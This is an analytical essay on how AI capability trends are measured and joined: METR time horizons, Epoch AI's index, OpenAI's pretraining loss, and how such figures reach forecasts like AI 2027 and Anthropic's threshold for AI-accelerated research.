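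Donahue tried the conversion on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before METR had published a result. The main estimate was 16 hours, but six curves fitted to the same 19 models gave estimates from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. Each curve explained more than 90% of the variation, and the one with the best fit gave the lowest estimate. METR later reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which counts against the lowest estimates but can't distinguish 16 hours from 27. Anthropic, which calculates its own version of the index, also acknowledged that few benchmarks were hard enough to pin down Mythos's score.

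Models with almost the same score can also have very different horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.7 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's September data, which should make its horizon about 26% longer, but METR measured it as about twice as long, at 12 hours compared with 5.9. The table starts from three models that METR has measured and applies the five-point rule to scores of 169 and 174, the November figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

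| Starting model | ECI | METR's time horizon | Converted horizon at 169 | Converted horizon at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.4 hours | 47 hours | 94 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 5.9 hours | 52 hours | 103 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 12.0 hours | 84 hours | 167 hours |

Press reports of METR's November update put Astra at about a working week, so the conversion gives roughly the right size but may be too high by up to a factor of two. For Fable 5.2, changing only the starting model moves the estimate from just over two working weeks to a month. If a doubling took six points instead of five, the estimate based on GPT-5 would fall from 94 hours to 54.

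These figures are estimates, not measurements, because a model can get a converted horizon without attempting any long tasks. Donahue's method gave Meta's Muse Spark a horizon of about five hours because Spark's overall score matched that of Claude Opus 4.5, although Spark was strongest on images and health questions. A high score also doesn't guarantee success at real work. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

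## What decides that two AI systems belong on the same trend line?

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists factors besides the model itself that can change its test score: the version of the test, the scaffold or instructions, the computing resources the model may use, and the person or program that does the scoring. Anyone who draws a trend line through several models' scores has to hold these factors constant or correct for them. No one has done this for the whole period since 2019, partly because the models of 2019 could not take the tests of 2026.

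### GPT-2 and the agents

METR's line starts at GPT-2, with a time horizon of two seconds. METR tested GPT-2 only on the very short SWAA tasks. It recorded failures on the longer tasks without running the model, because the stronger GPT-3 had failed them. This probably didn't distort the result, since with the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier example, METR's formula gives a model with a two-second horizon about a 0.5% chance of completing a 15-minute task.

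The short tasks are a bigger problem. If METR compared the probabilities GPT-2 gave to a list of answers, as Rein recalled, then GPT-2 only had to favor the right answer, while later models had to produce their own. A model can pass a multiple-choice question by luck, and METR's formula doesn't account for guessing. If every question has four options, a model that can work out a third of the answers and guesses the rest will pass 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50% of the questions, which is the rate that defines the time horizon. Without the options it would pass only 33%, so its horizon would be shorter. Psychologists correct for this with a version of item response theory that includes a parameter for guessing.

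Even a large error in GPT-2's time horizon would not change the long-run trend much. A straight line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 covers 13.2 doublings in 81 months, or one every 6.1 months. If GPT-2's horizon should have been eight seconds, the doubling time would be 7.2 months, and if it should have been half a second, 5.3 months. Leaving out the early models has a larger effect, cutting METR's doubling time from 196 days to 131.

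Human working time puts a two-second question and a two-day project on one scale, but models' progress from two seconds to two minutes may have had different causes from their progress from two hours to two days. A forecaster who uses the 196-day figure has to assume that the early growth is still informative about the later growth.

### Scaffolds, budgets and missing systems

METR tests different models in different scaffolds, including ReAct, Triframe and the commercial programming tools Claude Code and Codex. Its staff choose the scaffold and then check whether the model had a large enough token budget. They are trying to get the best performance from each model, which is sensible because a fixed scaffold would favor the models it suited. But the results then also depend on the skill of METR's staff and the quality of the scaffolds available at the time, so some of the growth in time horizons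 could come from better scaffolds rather than better models.

For recent models, that share looks small. According to a February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Nikola Jurkovic measured time horizons with Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference from those measured with METR's usual scaffolds. Because this compares scaffolds from one period, it doesn't show whether a 2026 scaffold would have given GPT-4 a much longer horizon, which would change the slope of the line.

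Token budgets have mattered more since models began to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around that time in four measures of ability and found none in one of them, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, which a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML V2 allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If that is right, the acceleration happened in models with tools and looser limits, and a trend line drawn under tighter limits would miss it. One benchmark is weak evidence, though. A better test would plot each model's success against the money spent on it, so that analysts could compare old and new models at equal cost. METR's Tom Cunningham surveyed measures of this kind in July 2026.

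METR's chart also leaves out teams of agents. Each result is for one agent on one task, and METR excludes work that is easy to split up. This exclusion is reasonable for a set of separate mathematics problems but less so for a large software project, which people divide among themselves and then have to coordinate. A team of agents that did this well would have completed a long task, but the chart would not record it.

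Unreleased models are mostly missing too, because METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public. Developers have stronger models in the meantime. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that charts Anthropic released in December included three internal models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If developers always released models three months after finishing them, the trend line would be three months late but have the right slope. If the delay changes, the slope is wrong as well. Suppose the best finished models double their horizon every four months for two years, while the delay before release grows from two months to six. The six doublings would be spread over 28 months of releases instead of 24, so the measured doubling time would be 4.7 months.

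### A line from 2019 or from 2024

The starting year of the fit has a large effect on forecasts. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach a working month in about 24 months, in spring 2028. At the 3.6 months per doubling in METR's November update, they would reach it in about 12 months, in spring 2027.

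The table applies the same calculation to the three doubling times METR published in January 2026. It also extends each line 12 months from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes, to show what a forecaster would have expected by the November update.

| First year in the fit | Doubling time | Expected horizon in November 2026 | Expected date of a one-month horizon |
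|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | early 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | early 2027 |

Press reports of the update put the best models at about 40 hours, or a working week. The line starting in 2019 was too low by about a factor of two, and the line starting in 2024 was too high by a little more than that. The line starting in 2023 was therefore the closest, though this is only a rough comparison. One year's result also doesn't show how long the faster pace will last. The lines move further apart over time. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings from 16 hours, which would take four years at the slow rate and two at the fast one.

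A forecaster who drops the older models needs a reason to think the newer ones are improving differently. Forecasters usually cite reasoning training, and Epoch AI divides its own index at that point. It acknowledges that the division is not clean, because within a few months developers began to spend more computing on each answer, used reinforcement learning more heavily and released models that write out their reasoning. The estimated date of the change also depends on the measure. In METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, six months after the larger break in its own index and a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. With so few models, the six-month difference could be noise, but in that case the data are also too noisy to confirm that reasoning models caused the change.

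### One industry or several companies

Epoch AI's record line and METR's line both pool models from rival companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist separated Epoch AI's index by company in late 2026 and found that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Because OpenAI set most of the records in between, its trend became the industry's trend. This account is consistent with Epoch AI's table, which lists nine models that set records from March 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI made seven of them, Google DeepMind made two and Anthropic made none.

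The distinction matters because people have drawn strong conclusions from Anthropic's later acceleration. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic couldn't have had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, only later.

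Both explanations fit a single break in Anthropic's line, but they imply different trends after it. If Anthropic started late on reinforcement learning, its progress should settle into a new, steady pace, as OpenAI's apparently did. If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should keep accelerating as the models get better. A year of data after the break is probably too little to distinguish the two, and a single trend line for the whole industry would hide the difference anyway.

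Anthropic adapted software from Epoch AI to build the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so a score of 150 on the AECI doesn't mean the same as 150 on Epoch AI's index.

The choice of models can change how a trend looks, even on one index for one company. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of the AECI several times, with only public models, with only the large Opus models, and without the mid-sized Sonnet models. Two of the unreleased models in METR's graph have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them. dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the unreleased models add little independent evidence.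 At METR's recent trend of 29 points a year, 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress.

dprkay also suggested that the scores might combine a one-time jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with a smaller acceleration of 1.63 times. METR's assessment had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. The difference between 1.63 and 1.9 is modest, and dprkay was working from a published graph rather than the underlying data. Still, if a line begins with mid-sized models and ends with very large ones, part of its slope comes from the change in size. An analyst has to decide whether that is a kind of progress worth including or a reason to draw separate lines.

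### What pretraining loss measures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a measure that avoids most of these problems. It needs no human baseline, no scaffold and no collection of tasks, because it only records how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

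loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was e^(−0.904), or 40.5%. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to 41.6%.

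Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues explicitly for putting very different models on this line in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a huge body of data, and that developers' other techniques mostly harness the result. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, since a program that can guess what comes next needs to store less. Loss can therefore be expressed in bits, and GPT-4o's corresponds to 1.3 bits per token. If he is right, a model from 2022 and one from 2026 are both attempts to build the same thing, and loss measures how well each one succeeded. This argument goes further than METR's case for joining GPT-2 to modern agents, which rests on a shared unit and a good fit.

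OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, which it tested on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for METR, left out an unreleased OpenAI model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that and 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of 17% a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

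Loss figures also depend on conventions, such as how text is divided into tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its method of dividing text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. Suppose a model has a total loss of 900 on a passage of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.90. If a new method divides the same passage into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the average rises to 0.947. An uncorrected change of that size would hide more than two years of improvement at the old rate. The true decline before 2026 would then have been faster, and the speed-up would be roughly fourfold instead of sevenfold. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artifact of measurement. The blog expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI says it tested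 on only a small amount of text.

The flat stretch before 2026 may also reflect a problem at one company. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as the product of two years of research. Anthropic's loss curve gives gw's explanation some support. In an update to its post, METR said Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

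That curve came with Kaplan's reply to Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what models gain in that stage. According to Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. The difference is even larger for OpenAI's models.

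| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002, about five weeks of progress at OpenAI's old rate, while the index rose 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the index gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is clearly ahead of o3 on loss but 12 points behind it on the index. Someone charting loss would conclude that OpenAI made little progress between 2023 and late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, while someone charting the index would conclude that those years included one of the fastest periods of progress.

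The disagreement was reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but METR found no matching acceleration in Epoch AI's index or in its own similar scale, the METR Capability Index. In a note on December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that ability depends on both how well the pretrained model predicts text and how well the finished model uses additional output tokens. OpenAI could have improved mainly the use of output tokens until 2025 and text prediction after that. Models can write long answers when tested for either index, so both indices would reflect both improvements. This would explain why the indices kept a steady trend, but METR presents it only as a hypothesis, and Techkoll notes that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

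If the hypothesis is right, both lines are accurate about what they measure. Loss measures the pretrained network, which would be nearly the same in GPT-4o and o3. The index measures the finished model, including its later training and token budget, which differs greatly between the two. The finished model is more relevant for forecasting what AI will be able to do, because that is what people use. Loss is still a useful early sign, since developers can later apply reinforcement learning to a better base. But it can't be used to rank companies, because each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

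### An audit of the joins

A forecaster could try to settle such disagreements by analyzing all the measures for many models together. Costa tried this for compute and ability, but found too few complete records and published an audit of the records instead. The audit covers 62 systems up to August 12, 2026, including 27 closed systems and 35 open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Costa found the training compute of 43 systems in Epoch AI's estimates and other sources, and the time horizons of 26 in METR's data, but only seven systems had both.

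All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones don't, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. A line of time horizon against compute includes just the seven closed models, mostly old ones, whose developers revealed enough for an estimate. Costa fits such a line but treats it only as a description, since compute, algorithms, data and testing methods all changed together.

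Costa also measured the effect of METR's move from version 1.0 of its suite to version 1.1. Across the seven systems Costa compared, one doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If the new tasks had changed every horizon by the same factor, that figure would be exactly 1. At 1.21, a doubling time of seven months on the old scale becomes 5.8 months on the new one (5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval). METR had re-estimated 14 models, so Costa's comparison could have been larger, but reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 31 systems.

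Whether the scale has changed between two tests can depend on how scores are expressed. Costa compared the results of six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options. In log-odds, a one-unit gain on MMLU corresponded to a gain of 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro, so the scale barely changed. The figure was 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. Epoch AI's index uses log-odds, so its scale also depends on that choice.

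The audit also found little independent evidence. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon program. Although the results came from 16 sources, Costa calculates that they are as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 equally large ones. As Costa says, this isn't METR's fault, and METR's openness about changes in its tasks made the audit possible. But any bias in METR's methods would affect all 52 results, and there is no other long series of time horizons to check them against.

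Costa's audit says that none of the 35 open-weight systems has a time horizon from METR. That may be true of Costa's data, but it misleadingly suggests that METR never measured such models. METR's update log lists several: DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, some of Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot. METR added all of these in 2025, before version 1.1, and Costa used the version 1.1 data, which may explain why they are missing.

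Adding these models could nearly double the number of systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon, from seven to at least 13. This assumes that all the added models have compute estimates, as every open-weight system in the audit does. An analyst would first have to convert any horizons on the old scale to the new one, using a conversion factor that Costa could estimate only roughly.

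Costa recommends retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models each time a benchmark changes. Open-weight models suit this because a developer can't withdraw or quietly alter a model that others have already downloaded. GPT-2 is open-weight, so METR could still include it. Newer open-weight models would take more work, because before METR can test one on its private tasks, it has to find a company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the data.

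## How do the measured trends reach forecasts, company rules and laws?

Measurement conventions matter least when a journalist cites a trend to show that AI is advancing quickly, more when a forecaster uses the trend's growth rate in a calculation, and most when a company or legislature attaches duties to a measured quantity. If METR's doubling time is wrong by a month, a newspaper story about rapid progress is still true, but a forecast that depends on ten more doublings is off by ten months. If a rule has a numerical threshold, a small measurement error can determine whether the rule applies.

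### The chart in public

In October 2025 the New York Times called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", and in 2026 the newspaper compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI safety researcher, compared the chart to the Keeling curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped draw attention to climate change. Nguyen and Fithian, who cite all three comparisons, add that the time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the directly measured quantities behind Moore's law and the Keeling curve. METR also differs from an umpire in that it chooses the tasks and the unit itself rather than applying someone else's rules.

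Reporters often drop the details the numbers depend on. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the tech world as eagerly following each update to METR's chart, and reported that AI was getting twice as good every seven months. But METR had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling, which doesn't mean that its ability was doubling.

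AI companies cite the chart too. Anthropic used it in an essay on how AI is speeding up AI development, and wrote that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four. It gave three examples of task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, about a year apart: four minutes for Claude Opus 3, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Those examples imply a shorter doubling time of about 3.2 months. Anthropic extended the trend to tasks that take a person weeks, which it thought AI might manage in 2027.

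Nguyen and Fithian say that the chart helped start the campaign to slow AI down before the idea became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026. They name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the campaigners. But Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, two years before METR published the chart, so for him, at least, the chart was new evidence for a position he already held.

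### Numbers inside the forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a company builds an AI in 2027 that can do all of its programming, and this greatly speeds up AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the date. It forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition also requires that the company be able to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its research engineers, using only 5% of its computing budget.

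The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses METR's measurements in the simpler of its two models. The model starts from METR's 80% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 15 minutes. It then assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. That estimate draws on three doubling times from METR's paper: seven months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified.

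Jurkovic and Lifland also had to estimate how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's, and they could not learn much about this from METR's data. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 working months. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

The last major choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be faster than exponential, which they modeled by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The table combines these inputs, with 167 hours in a working month and 2,000 in a working year. It leaves out their adjustments for cost, speed, unreleased models and the help AI would give researchers.

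| Horizon needed | First doubling time | Date with steady doubling | Date with faster and faster doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 4.5 months | late 2028 | summer 2027 |
| 1.5 months | 7 months | early 2031 | end of 2028 |
| 10 years | 4.5 months | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |
| 10 years | 7 months | autumn 2034 | end of 2029 |

METR's data influence these dates, but so does the assumed shape. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 90% as long, then infinitely many doublings take only

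*T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. The forecast date then hardly depends on whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years or a thousand.

With all adjustments included, Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 from this model. Lifland's 80% range extended to 2039 and Jurkovic's to 2033. A month later, Lifland revised the model in response to feedback, and its median moved to 2029.

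Their second model also relied on METR. It started with the date when AI would reach a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems, and added time for the skills that the test leaves out. Forecasters who accepted the same measurements got different medians from the model: 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic, and 2032 for three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Much of the difference came from the time added for those skills. FutureSearch's forecasters thought that AI would need another 18 months to learn to work without outside feedback, compared with six months for Lifland and three for Jurkovic.

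The scenario was almost fully written before METR published its chart, so the chart also can't have been the original reason for the scenario's dates. The scenario's public model uses METR's numbers to represent a view that had already been formed.

The AI Futures Project has continued to use METR's data. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* accepts a straight line on a chart as a good starting point for a forecast, though not the whole of it. The group's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than its previous model did. A large part of the change came from lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before that point. This moved the date further than the choice between 4.5 and seven months does in the table's first two rows.

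### Two forecasts that METR's later results overtook

Greenblatt relied more on the doubling time in August 2025, after METR had tested GPT-5. Greenblatt expected horizons to double every 170 days. At that rate, the 50% horizon would grow from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to two working weeks around the start of 2028, and an 80% success rate on month-long tasks would take about four years. Reaching that success rate by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that a 25% chance.

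Greenblatt based the rest of the forecast on judgment. The median estimate was about two years to get from month-long tasks to the full automation of research engineering, then another three to 18 months for the rest of AI research. Together these steps lowered the probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

If the best models' time horizon had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's level, it would have reached about 15 hours fifteen months later, or about 23 hours starting from the higher figure METR gave GPT-5 after changing its tasks. Press reports of METR's November 2026 update put the best models at about 40 hours. The update's doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is closer to the pace Greenblatt had thought unlikely than to the one Greenblatt expected.

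Cotra had more recent data in January 2026 but a similar problem. Cotra's forecast for the end of the year had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. When METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra didn't take the exact figure literally but found the individual results more persuasive. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. In early March Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

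That correction may have been too large. If the best models were at 40 hours in mid-November, doubling every 3.6 months would bring them to about 53 hours by the end of December. But the earlier conversions from Epoch AI's index gave Claude Fable 5.2 between 94 and 167 hours, so Cotra's March forecast could look roughly right by those conversions and twice too high by the 53-hour projection.

Cotra also questioned whether time horizons still make sense for tasks this long. Several people can usually work on different parts of a month-long software project at once, which is hard to do with a one-hour repair. A colleague at METR therefore proposed measuring how many days a large team would need. This would give much lower figures for long projects that are easy to divide, so forecasters could not simply extend the old trend line.

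A change to the tests can quickly affect a forecast. After METR changed its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* treated the shorter doubling time as a sign of short timelines and gave a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The post predicted that progress would slow again once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. But part of the faster pace came from METR's new tasks, as METR had warned.

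### Forecasts built on other evidence

Some forecasters don't start from measured trends. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave more weight to models' lack of continual learning, the way an employee gets better at a job by doing it, than to any measured trend. Patel argued that large companies had not reorganized their work around language models because it was hard to get ordinary humanlike labor out of them. Time horizons could rise without models gaining this ability, since each of METR's tasks starts from scratch.

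Revenue is a way to check AI progress outside the laboratory, because customers pay only for what they find useful. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

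Two companies' combined revenue can accelerate like this even if neither company's growth rate is rising. Suppose one has $90 million in revenue and triples it every year, while another has $10 million and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue rises 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Todd's evidence is independent of METR's tasks and Epoch AI's benchmarks, but anyone who uses it still has to decide whether to treat several companies' revenue as a single trend.

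### Anthropic's factor of two

Measured trends have most directly affected a company rule at Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links safety measures to the level of risk its models pose, and one threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the two conditions for that threshold in the policy's July 2026 version. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in ability to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than growth in computing power or some other input.

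Applying the first condition requires choosing a measure of ability and a period for comparison. In its November assessment, METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, to compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence that Anthropic redacted, and judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. EconoTimes reports that METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3.

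An analyst could defend other choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may have trained its models less specifically for benchmarks than its competitors did. If the first explanation is right, the 1.9 figure is probably too high.

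The ratio also changes as new models are added. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had earlier estimated it in its documents at no less than 1.5 and at about 1.7. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR reached 1.9 after adding recent unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with only public models, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its larger Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace.

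Whether Anthropic's progress has literally doubled depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. If the recent trend is 29 points a year, as dprkay read it from METR's graph, a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of 15.3 points a year, while a ratio of exactly two implies 14.5. These differ by less than one point a year, and the AECI's choice of benchmarks could easily cause a difference that small.

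The baseline starts in March 2024, a month before the start of a 90% acceleration that Epoch AI found in its own index. METR was therefore comparing recent progress with a period that was already fast for the industry, which makes a doubling more impressive. But OpenAI's models produced most of that acceleration, and Anthropic's progress was comparatively slow at the time. If "the fastest sustained rate" means the fastest rate at any company, Anthropic's own record is too easy a standard.

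AI was also already providing some help during METR's baseline period. Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that chatbots and programming assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster from 2022 to 2024. If AI had already raised Anthropic's overall pace by 10% during the baseline period, the ratio to a pace without AI would be 2.1 instead of 1.9.

The second condition is no more exact than the first. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to 1.72 times the old pace (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). At that share, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to double it (80% of the extra 1.25 is 1). Cotra's summary suggests a looser test, in which progress doubles and AI is a plausible main cause.

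On that reading, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra then used the ratio to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers. Progress comes from both growing compute and better algorithms. If algorithms account for a share *s* of normal progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then algorithmic progress must become

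1 + 1/*s*

times as fast for total progress to double. That is three times for a share of one half and 2.5 times for two thirds. Cotra allowed a range of two to three. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI doesn't supply. If labor and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final guess was about ten.

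Some Anthropic staff gave a similar figure of up to 12 in informal polls. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long, and it found that AI had yet to carry out major model-training tasks by itself. Cotra's tenfold estimate therefore depends mostly on the model of research, in which a modest change to the measured ratio has a large effect. METR's figure for all developers is a total speed-up of 1.4. If algorithms account for half of progress, that figure would require them to improve 1.8 times as fast and labor to speed up only about threefold.

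### Who decided that Anthropic had crossed it

METR had been examining Anthropic's claims about this threshold for months. In May, METR (2026) judged that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey that had a small sample and overly coarse questions. An index avoids those faults, but its result depends on which models and benchmarks it includes.

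In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also called a doubling plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

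In early November Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this determination concerned expected future models and the overall rate of progress. On November 9, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both expected and observed progress.

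Anthropic made the decision, and METR's published figure did not settle it, since 1.9 is below two and the interval includes values on both sides. But METR's assessment used an index adapted from Epoch AI's, so both organizations helped provide the evidence that outsiders could use to judge the decision. It is harder to tell how much METR influenced Anthropic, which had had its own estimates near two since August but had also had METR's staff working with its data for eleven weeks.

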